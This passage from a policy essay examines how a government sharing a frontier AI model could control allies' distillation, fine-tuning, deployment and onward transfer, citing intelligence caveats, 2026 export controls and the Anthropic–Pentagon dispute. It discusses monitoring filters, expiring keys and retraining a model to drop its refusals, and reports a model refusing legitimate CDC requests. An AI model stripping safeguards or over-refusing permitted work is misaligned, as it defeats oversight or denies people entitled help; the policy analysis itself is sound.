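Myers and Liskov noted an early version of this problem in the tax example, where a customer could learn about the firm's secret database by requesting many tax forms and studying them. They proposed charging more for each form than the leaked information was worth. A provider of hosted access could likewise charge for bulk use or limit it. But if B has the weights, it can produce as many answers as its computers allow, and A won't see any of them.

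Export law doesn't yet fill the gap. According to Just Security, the American agencies responsible had issued no authoritative guidance on outputs.

Researchers have made some progress in detecting distillation. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. They measure how much the probability of each possible teacher's answers rose between the two versions. The teacher whose answers gained the most is the likely source.

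They tested this on 19 models they had distilled themselves, with four possible teachers for each. The method identified the right teacher every time. When they ignored the earlier version and looked only at which answers were most probable under the suspect model, they did worse than guessing for two of the three real teachers.

Picking out a model's teacher from a list that includes it is easier than deciding whether the model was distilled at all. To reduce false accusations, Rawat and colleagues require the same teacher to come first by a clear margin on two separate sets of prompts. They concentrated on the simplest case, in which a model has one teacher and learns from it in the last stage of training.

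B could also refuse to hand over the earlier version. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a method that works without the teacher's weights, but it uses the suspect model's weights, which B would also have to provide. The agreement should therefore require B to keep earlier versions of its own models and show them to the neutral laboratory on request.

A consent rule also needs a sensible definition of distillation. Model-written text is now common on the internet, so B could train on some of A's answers without knowing it, and a rule against any use of outputs in training would put B in breach. A better rule would require consent before B deliberately collects A's answers to train another model, or gives a third party enough of them to do so.

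### Which changes should need consent?

The agreement should treat changing a model separately from passing it on. For onward transfer, anything B makes from A's weights, including adapters, should count as A's weights. Otherwise B could avoid the third-party rule with a little fine-tuning. For changes that B keeps to itself, A has three main options.

Requiring **consent for every change** gives A the most control and is easy to write down. But a team fine-tuning a model may try dozens of versions in a week. With A allowed ten working days to answer each request, B would either stop improving the model or stop asking. A would also learn a good deal about B's secret work from the requests.

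Under a **notice-only** rule, B tells A what it changed and why, and A can object but not forbid. B doesn't have to wait for approval, and A stays informed about its model. If A dislikes the changes, it can withhold its next model. This is reasonable for a version tuned for translation or document sorting, but much less so for one trained to attack computer networks, because B will already have it by the time A objects.

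With a consent threshold, B needs permission only if a change makes the model significantly more dangerous or removes safeguards. The nuclear rule is somewhat similar. It always requires approval for enrichment and reprocessing, but for other alterations only when the material is sensitive.

A threshold needs a test that both sides accept. Suppose A's model solves 30 per cent of the problems on a hacking test, and B needs consent for any version that scores at least 5 percentage points higher. If the test has 400 problems and chance affects the two scores independently, a version with no extra skill would reach the threshold about one time in 16. With 2,000 problems, the chance falls to about one in 3,500.

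B should compare each version with the model A originally supplied. If B compared each version only with the previous one, five successive gains of 4 points would add up to 20 points without ever requiring consent.

Safeguards need a separate measure, because a model can become more dangerous without becoming more skilled. The partners could agree on a list of requests that the original model refuses and require consent if a new version answers more than a few of them. The test copies that B's safety institute modifies should be exempt.

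B can't always know the result before it trains the model, so it should ask for consent first when the training is meant to remove refusals or improve a listed skill. In other cases it could train freely, run the tests, and ask for consent before using any version that exceeds the threshold. As the example with D's messages showed, A may not be allowed to run the tests itself, so B's own testing body would have to run them and report the scores.

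The threshold seems the best of the three options, with notice for changes below it and standing consent for routine ones such as compression. It depends on B reporting its scores honestly, but so do the other two.

The partners should also decide when A's claim ends. Nuclear safeguards last as long as the recipient holds the material, because plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years. But a model that was exceptional when A supplied it may be ordinary a few years later. Once anyone can download a public model with the same abilities, B has little reason to keep asking A's permission to change models derived from the one A supplied.

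## Could the originator control how a partner deploys a model?

Service B can use A's model in ways A never agreed to, even if B never alters the model or passes it on. Intelligence services have a similar worry about reports, so ORCON and many caveats require the originator's consent before anyone acts on the information.

### How does a recipient get permission to act?

Plouffe (2014), the commissioner who reviewed the work of Canada's signals-intelligence agency, describes how the agency handles requests for what it calls "action-on", meaning any action, or decision to act, that is based on intercepted communications and might endanger the source.

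Suppose the agency intercepts a call about the forty detonators, and the buyer is Canadian. With some exceptions, its report will call him only "a named Canadian". If the border agency wants his name, it must fill in a form, where it identifies the report, chooses a reason from a list and cites any Canadian law he may have broken. It must also explain how the name relates to its own work and what action it is considering. An analyst recommends whether to approve the request, which then goes to more senior officials.

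If they approve, the border agency gets the name. A caveat attached to it forbids further action without approval from the agency's policy office, and any use in court without approval from the agency's chief. Permission to act usually involves rewriting the information to hide that it came from an interception.

The agency received 1,968 requests for hidden names in the year to June 2013. Plouffe's office examined 408 of them and found that the disclosures complied with the law. But a number of the NSA's requests contained the same general justification whatever the case, though Canadian staff could explain each request when asked. A later review by another watchdog made "several troublesome findings" about how the agency disclosed information on Canadians, according to a Canadian judgment on the Federal Court of Appeal's website.

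### Why is a model's purpose harder to define?

The Canadian procedure works because each request concerns particular names in a particular report. A knows what its report contains, so it can work out what B might do with it and whether that would expose the informant. Because an arrest is hard to hide, A will also often find out what B did.

A model has no fixed contents of this sort. The same weights can translate a letter or write code for breaking into a power station's computers, and A can't list in advance everything B might ask for.

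A also wants control for a different reason. Acting on a report can expose a source, whereas using a model without permission usually reveals none of A's secrets. A is more likely to object to the use itself, for example because it could kill people. The closest precedent in the Canadian procedure is a rule for sharing outside the Five Eyes, which requires the agency to consider whether someone might be mistreated as a result. Only eight of the disclosures in Plouffe's review were of this kind.

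A also cannot approve each use individually. If 200 analysts each ask a model 50 questions a day, that makes 10,000 questions a day, more than the number of requests the Canadian agency would receive in five years at its 2012–13 rate. Consent therefore has to cover whole purposes. As with reports, a broad purpose like "national security" would rule out almost nothing, while a narrow one like "finding flaws in the tax authority's payment software" would require B to ask A for new consent every few weeks.

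### Three ways to write the clause

Suppose A gives B a model for finding flaws in the software on B's national networks, so that B can repair them. A year later, B wants to expand the model's use in three ways. Its military wants to use it to break into an adversary's networks. Its police want to use it to unlock seized phones and sort through the messages on them. B also wants to let staff from C, its partner in a military coalition, use the model at their joint headquarters.

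The earlier sample clause on onward transfer would not stop C's staff from putting questions to the model, because under that clause, letting someone do so is not a transfer of weights. A therefore needs a separate clause on use, and there are three main ways to write it.

| Type of clause | Sample wording | Offensive operations | Police work | C's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Allowed purposes** | "The recipient may use the model only to find and repair flaws in software on its own national networks." | No | No, except to protect the police's own systems | Only for work on B's networks |
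| **Forbidden purposes** | "The recipient may use the model for any lawful purpose except breaking into computer systems or devices without their owners' permission." | No | Sorting messages, but not unlocking phones without permission | Yes, for anything not forbidden |
| **Consent for each new purpose** | "The recipient may use the model for the purpose and users in the annex. Any others require the originator's prior written consent." | If A agrees | If A agrees | If A agrees |

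A list of allowed purposes protects A best because it rules out any use A failed to foresee, but it also prevents B from using the model for many harmless tasks, such as translating a technical manual.

A list of forbidden purposes gives B much more freedom but protects A only against the dangers A thought of. The sample wording would let B's police use the model to track political protesters if B's law allowed it. It also doesn't limit who may use the model, so C's staff could use it for their own country's purposes.

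Requiring consent for each new purpose means A doesn't have to predict every use, but the requests reveal B's plans. If B asks to use the model against a particular country's air defences, A learns that B may be preparing an attack. B could ask permission for "offensive cyber operations" in general, but A would then have little idea what it was approving.

All three clauses are hard to apply to the results of permitted work. Finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and attacking a system, and B may use the same email software as its adversary. B's defenders could properly use the model to find a flaw in that software. If B's military then read their findings and used the flaw to break into the adversary's email, B could say that it had used the model only for defence.

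The clause should therefore cover the model's answers as well as the model itself. It could also require B to report every flaw to the software's maker within 30 days. A could check this roughly by running its own copy of the model on popular programs and asking their makers whether they had already heard about the flaws it found.

The best arrangement is probably a fairly broad list of allowed purposes and users. Anything else would go through a consent procedure with a deadline. A should also list the few uses it would always refuse, so that B knows them before it signs. The testers, auditors and courts that examine the model need an exemption.

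### What can the originator observe and stop?

| Form of access | What A can observe | How A can stop a use |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosted access** | Questions and answers, if A or its developer runs the machines and may read the records | Refuse the request, close the account or withdraw the model, all at once |
| **Weights in a sealed facility** | Whatever the approved software reports, such as the number of questions | Put filters in the approved software, or refuse to renew the key |
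| **Weights held outright** | Only what B reports, or what becomes public | No direct way; A can only withhold later models or other help |

Under hosted access, a provider can monitor, reconfigure, limit or revoke the use of a model, as Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) points out. But the provider's control depends on who runs the machines. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security users, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov's software recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model and no technical way to enforce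 its limits, so it had little more control over use than if it had handed over the weights.

In a sealed facility, A could release a new key to the protected hardware each month and approve the software that runs there. That software could include a filter that blocks forbidden requests without anyone at A reading them. But a filter checks only the request, and "Find a way to take over this mail server" is the same request whether the server belongs to B or to its adversary.

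Limiting the model's connections would work better in this case. The approved software could let the model reach only the network addresses of B's own systems, so B could not direct it at the adversary's server. B could still install the same email software on its own network and use the model to look for flaws in it.

A could also train the model to refuse certain requests, but this can block legitimate work. According to the California court's order, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem.

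If A refuses to renew B's key, B can still use the model until the current key expires. If keys last a month and A discovers a forbidden use on the second day, B can carry on for four more weeks, which is long enough for many cyberattacks. Once B holds the weights outright, A can't stop the use at all, and B can train the model to stop refusing requests.

### Checking use means reading a partner's secrets

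The most direct way for A to check how B uses the model is to read B's questions. But if B asks the model to find flaws in B's power grid, the record of the answers is a guide to attacking the grid. If B's spies use the model, their questions may reveal whom they are watching.

B would in effect be supplying intelligence to A and could attach its own caveats. B would be the originator of the records, so A would need B's consent to show them to the company that made the model. That company may be the only one that can tell whether a strange series of requests was an attempt to get around the safeguards.

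If A settled for statistics, such as the number of questions a filter flagged, it would learn very little about whether B was keeping to the agreement. Suppose B's staff ask 10,000 questions in a day, ten of which break the agreement. The filter catches nine of these but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, or about 100 harmless questions. Only about one in twelve of the 109 flagged questions is a real breach, and someone has to read them to find out which.

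That person could be an inspector from B's own oversight body, who would tell A only whether B had kept to the agreed purposes. Germany's Independent Control Council and Britain's intelligence commissioner already read secret files for their own countries. A would have to trust the inspector's judgement, especially on a use that B's government badly wanted. A could instead send a few cleared officers to read flagged questions inside B's facility, without taking copies home. This would give A better evidence, but B would have to keep its most sensitive work off the model or accept that A's officers might see it.

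### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A recipient may also refuse any limits on use, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked it to remove the remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

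At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the formal designation followed on 3 March.

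The Pentagon's stated reasons included Anthropic's ability to change the model's weights and safeguards. It also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. A senior official wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. If one question can cause this much alarm, the agreement needs to give the originator the right to ask about use from the start.

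Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so two courts reviewed his decisions. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under the narrower law. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had no real basis to believe the company would sabotage its model. The judge noted that the Pentagon had continued negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the ban, and that the government was still discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work.

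On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that a supplier can be a risk under a 2018 procurement law without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

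The same standard could not apply to both designations, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower definition. But the two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The September ruling stands in the meantime.

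Whatever happens on appeal, a government that doesn't accept a supplier's limits can buy from someone else. The California judge, who ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. The courts disagreed only about what else the Pentagon could do to a company that refused its terms.

The strongest argument for the Pentagon is that armed forces need to know their tools will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The appeals court answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

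This is a problem for an originator, because it would enforce a limit on use through filters, expiring keys and control over updates. Under the appeals court's reasoning, a recipient could treat these controls as security risks even if the originator was completely honest about them.

The dispute is weaker evidence about how governments would treat each other, because Hegseth objected to a veto held by a private company, while states routinely accept purpose limits on one another's intelligence. The Pentagon had also used Claude Gov under Anthropic's restrictions for several months before it asked for their removal. But Washington's attitude to such limits depended on whether it was imposing them or subject to them. In June, the Commerce Department claimed a much broader veto over foreign use of Anthropic's models than Anthropic had ever sought over the Pentagon's use.

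A could make limits easier for B to accept by fixing them before the handover and promising not to change the filters or withhold keys during a military operation. B's commanders would then know what the model would do. But if B broke the agreement during an operation, A would have to wait until the operation ended to respond.

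## Would allied governments accept such terms?

The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's limits because it had other suppliers. An ally that wants a frontier model has fewer suppliers to choose from, so it may accept a veto that the Pentagon would not. How strict a veto it accepts will depend on how much better the model is than the alternatives and how often the ally expects A to use the veto against it.

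### What does each side gain and lose?

The veto gives A a reason to share more. If B could give the weights to anyone, A would have to worry about every country B might choose, and would probably offer only hosted access or an older model. With a consent rule, A can concentrate on whether it trusts B.

B gets the better model, but its bargaining position weakens as it comes to rely on that model. Suppose B's hospitals, tax authority and cyber defenders all build services on it. If the defenders find that the model misreads the control software in B's power stations, they can't retrain it without A's consent. B also needs A's consent to give a copy to the neighbouring country that shares its electricity grid. Each new service makes switching to another model more expensive, so A can demand more in return for its consent.

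Invented figures can show when the bargain is still worth it. Suppose A's model is worth 10 a year to B, and the best model B could use without anyone's permission is worth 6. B then gains 4 a year by using A's model, but would lose 15 if it had to move all its services to the other one. If the chance that A forces this move in any year is q, B loses 15q a year on average, so it should accept if q is below 4/15, or about 27 per cent. If the other model improves until it is worth 9, the limit falls to 1/15, or about 7 per cent.

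Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls the gap between the best systems and cheap or open ones the "frontier premium". When the premium is large, allies will tolerate a lot to get the best model. But Winter-Levy expects Washington to have the incentive and the ability to restrict access if progress is also fast. Allies may therefore be most willing to accept a veto when A has the least reason to offer generous terms.

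### Why is reciprocity weaker than in intelligence?

Intelligence partners each hold secrets that the others want. Under the mutual veto of 1946, if Britain or the United States refused unreasonably, the other could refuse in return. Canada also has something to withhold, although it is a net importer of intelligence.

The best American models have no equal among the allies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led proposal, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. If B makes no frontier models, a clause that gives both governments the same veto is not reciprocal in practice. A could refuse nine of B's requests out of ten, and B could not retaliate in kind because A would never need B's permission.

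### What can allies offer in return?

Allies' most obvious source of leverage over such terms is chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that American firms design the leading AI chips but depend on ASML in the Netherlands, TSMC in Taiwan, and companies in Japan and South Korea to make them. Allies could threaten to put these resources into a joint project of their own. Belfield admits that the threat is not very credible, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence against China. Chicago Policy Review adds that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the harder Washington will try to replace it with domestic production.

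Withholding chip supplies is also too drastic a response to most disputes under a consent rule. The Netherlands is very unlikely to stop exporting chipmaking machines because Washington took three weeks to answer a request. This leverage probably works best once, at the start, to obtain written terms. European governments may already have missed one such opportunity. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, in late June 2026, while the White House was still restricting their access to models.

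Britain can offer help with testing. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the American government's testing centre has roughly 30 staff and about a tenth of the funding of its British counterpart. Washington dropped its request that developers keep new models from the British testers, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But it gave no public reason, so this is weak evidence that it needed their help. It could also replace that help fairly cheaply. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped American centre would cost about $84 million a year.

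Data may be a better basis for reciprocity. If B supplies secret training data with conditions attached, A needs B's consent to share the resulting model, which would restore something like the 1946 arrangement. Abecassis and colleagues note that most of the data for training frontier models is already public, so this approach would work mainly for specialised models, such as one that recognises submarines from sound recordings.

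An ally should get its rights in writing before it contributes anything. During the Second World War, Britain and Canada gave research and some of their scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Belfield notes that the two countries had no part in the project's decisions, and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

### What did allies conclude from June 2026?

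The 18 days of export controls gave allies a reason to raise their estimate of q. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". An Emirati minister told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

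But European governments kept asking for access. The day after the controls ended, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission looked forward to more talks with Anthropic about Mythos, though he ruled out bargaining over EU law. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European allies demanding access before NATO's July summit in Ankara while also building their own defence AI. This suggests they would accept fairly restrictive terms for hosted access. It is weaker evidence that they would accept such terms for model weights, which nobody was offering them.

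A Chicago Policy Review article predicts that Washington will keep the best versions of American AI systems at home and offer allies versions of the same systems that are delayed, monitored, limited or revocable. Close allies such as Britain and Japan would bargain for better models, shorter delays and protection against sudden withdrawal. In return, the article suggests, they should accept common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting, controls on who uses the models, and limits on onward transfer.

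This is close to the bargain behind the third-party rule, and it seems the most likely outcome. It would also make Washington less likely to hand over the weights, because hosting the model lets it change what each ally can do at any time. Washington has little reason to give up that control unless an ally needs to run the model on its own secret networks.

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls for a transatlantic forum where governments could settle such disputes early. It argues that existing export-control groups are too slow because they have many members, decide by consensus and take a long time to update their lists. It also argues that no credible control regime for frontier AI can work without the allies that supply parts of the chip industry. Chip controls do need those allies, but in June the US government cut off two hosted models without any ally's help.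 A forum could still help governments agree on criteria and deadlines, but it would need some power over refusals to do more than hear complaints.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that frontier models raise real security questions. Its main objection is that a few government officials now decide who gets access as a matter of national security, using criteria that outsiders can't see, such as the classified test under the June executive order. The EU's AI Act also lets officials demand access to models, but the legal basis for doing so is public.

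RUSI wants shared, published criteria for what triggers a review and who counts as a trusted partner, with some recourse for those left out. It acknowledges that standards bodies may move too slowly, so it proposes agreeing on minimum disclosure rules now and formal standards later. An ally could ask for the same in a consent agreement. If A publishes its grounds for refusal beforehand, B can at least avoid building services that depend on requests A will reject.

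Another objection is that allies have little reason to join a review system run by the government that cut them off. Rasser calls this the hardest question. He replies that the models allies use are overwhelmingly American anyway, and that a system with public rules and court review would give them information about those models that they couldn't get alone. If governments recognised one another's tests, companies would also avoid repeating them in every country. His plan starts with mutual recognition and leaves common export controls as a long-term aim, so allies might wait years for a say in who may receive a model.

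### Would a veto push allies towards Chinese models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), who criticise the controls in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and advertised its borderless access. A Japanese lab soon promoted its own model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, Chinese open models accounted for under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

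These facts show that alternatives exist, but they don't show that the order drove many users away. Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order can only have affected when and how it released the model. Most of the growth on OpenRouter must have come before June, because the article appeared on 1 July. OpenRouter's users also choose a model for each request, which a health ministry can't easily do.

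The alternatives have since improved, however. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported in August that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had reached frontier-level performance. That reduces the advantage of restricted models over the alternatives, so an ally should accept less risk of a veto.

Chicago Policy Review replies that Europe would only trade dependence on the United States for deeper dependence on China. This is convincing for hosted Chinese services but less so for open weights, which an ally can download, alter and pass on without asking anyone. The ally would still depend on China for the next version. Abecassis and colleagues expect that, as open models approach dangerous capabilities, security agencies will press developers to stop publishing weights. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, adds that open models, largely from China, carry extra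 risks. Even so, some countries may prefer them to American models they could lose access to at any time.

Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, made a similar case to Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), saying that abruptly removing the best models from all foreign use had made the strategy behind the American AI export programme irrelevant. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, compares the removal to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance that year. The leaks led foreign customers to look for alternatives to American technology, and distrust lasted long after Washington had added safeguards.

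Graylin and Rosenwasser criticize the controls but accept that they had a serious purpose, because a model as good at hacking as Mythos could give a hostile group real advantages if its safeguards failed. A consent rule is narrower than the June order, so it might drive away fewer allies, unless A refuses so often that the rule amounts to a ban.

### Could middle powers build their own?

Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries without frontier models face a choice between relying on American or Chinese systems, which the supplier can restrict or degrade, and falling behind economically and militarily. They propose that these countries pool computing power, researchers and data in a joint project, with CERN and Airbus as precedents. Members would share licences to the resulting models, possibly in proportion to what they contributed.

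The argument for pooling is that several countries can split the large fixed cost of training. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading training run would cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and the computers for it about $20.6 billion. They valued the computing sites Europe had already planned at more than €20 billion. But a developer also needs to run many experiments, and American firms are spending far more. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest American firms' spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at roughly $725 billion. Much of that spending is for serving customers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a pooled project would probably still struggle to keep up with those firms.

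The proposal also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The figure includes people born elsewhere who now work for American companies, so it is a count of people the project might try to recruit.

Such a project would escape A's veto over models, but it would still need chips from American companies, as the proposal acknowledges, and the US government could restrict those. Members would also need rules for consent among themselves. The proposal suggests that their different interests would make it harder to withhold a model from everyone, but those differences could also make it harder to agree on giving a copy to a new partner.

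The idea of cooperation has gained support since June. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can keep meaningful control over their technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes Canada as pursuing both its own capacity and coalitions on particular issues. Even a joint model somewhat behind the frontier would help an ally that stays with A, because a refusal does less harm when the ally has a better fallback.

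### Which terms would make a veto tolerable?

After June, several writers proposed limits on Washington's power over hosted models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) calls for public criteria, a notice period, a written finding and an appeal. It would also have emergency orders expire after 30 days unless the government renewed them with new evidence. Rasser proposes similar rules with court review. Neither covers weights that one government has given another, so applying these ideas to shared weights, and judging who would bear the burden of each term, is inference.

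| Term | Who bears most of the cost (inferred) | Nearest precedent or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Standing consent for named allies** | A | The approved list for Mythos 5 |
| **Silence means yes after a deadline** | A | None; Rasser and the Atlantic Council would let restrictions lapse |
| **Written reasons for refusal** | A, though the cost is small | ORCON; Atlantic Council |
| **Emergency use with later notice** | A | American rules on emergency disclosure |
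| **No withdrawal of versions already supplied** | A and the company that made the model | Chicago Policy Review would reserve withdrawal for emergencies |
| **Joint ownership of jointly trained models** | Both | Abecassis and colleagues |
| **An appeal body** | A, with some cost to B | Rasser's court review |

A could give standing consent by naming the allies to which B may pass the weights, much as Commerce listed the organisations to which Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence. This would increase the risk of a leak. If each holder has a 2 per cent chance of a leak in a year, ten holders have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one. A should be able to remove a country from the list for future transfers, but B needs enough notice to avoid promising a copy it can't deliver.

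**Silence means yes.** Treating a missed deadline as consent would stop A from refusing simply by not answering. Silence should still count as refusal for onward transfers, as in the sample clause, but it could count as consent for less dangerous requests, such as letting B's tax authority use the model to translate letters. A would have to employ enough staff to answer in time, and might consent by default because of a staff absence. It might also refuse everything on the last day to be safe, so it should have to give reasons for refusing.

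**Written reasons.** Giving written reasons for a refusal is a small burden on A in most cases. The exception is a refusal based on secret intelligence, for instance that C's defence ministry employs a spy. A could then give B a general reason and show the evidence only to cleared members of the appeal body.

The terms should allow for emergencies. Suppose A has approved the model only for translation, and hackers shut down B's hospitals. B should be able to use the model to find the flaw they exploited without waiting for A's approval, provided it tells A within 24 hours. The risk for A is that B will call too many things emergencies, so the permission should end after a few days and never extend to handing over the model's weights. If C needs help, its staff can put questions to the model on B's machines.

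A may also want an emergency power to suspend use, perhaps after discovering a dangerous flaw. The Atlantic Council's 30-day limit would prevent an indefinite suspension, but it would not have shortened the June suspension, which lasted less than 30 days. B should therefore ask for a first review within 72 hours, the period Rasser proposes for checking urgent claims.

A **no-withdrawal** term is probably the most valuable one for B. If B can keep the version it has, a dispute with A no longer forces it to move every service at once. Suppose that lowers the cost of moving from 15 to 5. With the original premium of 4, B could then accept an 80 per cent annual chance of losing access to newer models, up from 27 per cent. With a premium of 1, it could still accept a 20 per cent chance.

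What A gives up depends on how it supplied the model. If B holds the weights outright, A couldn't have enforced a withdrawal, so it loses mainly the legal right to demand one. With hosted access or a sealed facility, A loses a power it could use, and the company has to keep an old model running. A would reasonably insist on an exception for serious breaches. B would still be at a disadvantage, because its cyber defenders would be using an ageing model against attackers with newer ones.

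A promise from the company would not be enough on its own. RUSI notes that Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That promise might reassure a customer, but it doesn't bind the government that would give the order.

If A and B train a model together, they could own it jointly. Each could use and alter its own copy but would need the other's consent to transfer it to anyone else. A would lose exclusive control of techniques its companies developed, and B would give A a veto over transfers of a model that contains B's data. Abecassis and colleagues propose protecting what each partner brings and sharing what the partners develop together, including trade secrets. Belfield doubts that Washington would accept equal votes in a joint frontier project, and expects it to consult allies but make the decisions itself. Joint ownership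 is therefore more realistic for specialised models, where the ally's data matters most.

The two governments could set up a panel to hear B's appeals when A refuses to let it share a model, with one member from each side and a chair acceptable to both. A would give up some of its freedom to refuse, and B would have to explain secret plans to outsiders. A is unlikely to let a panel order it to release weights to a country it distrusts, but the panel could rule that a refusal was unreasonable. B could then suspend something it had promised in return, such as new training data. That would give B a limited way to retaliate without threatening the whole alliance, provided A valued what B had promised.
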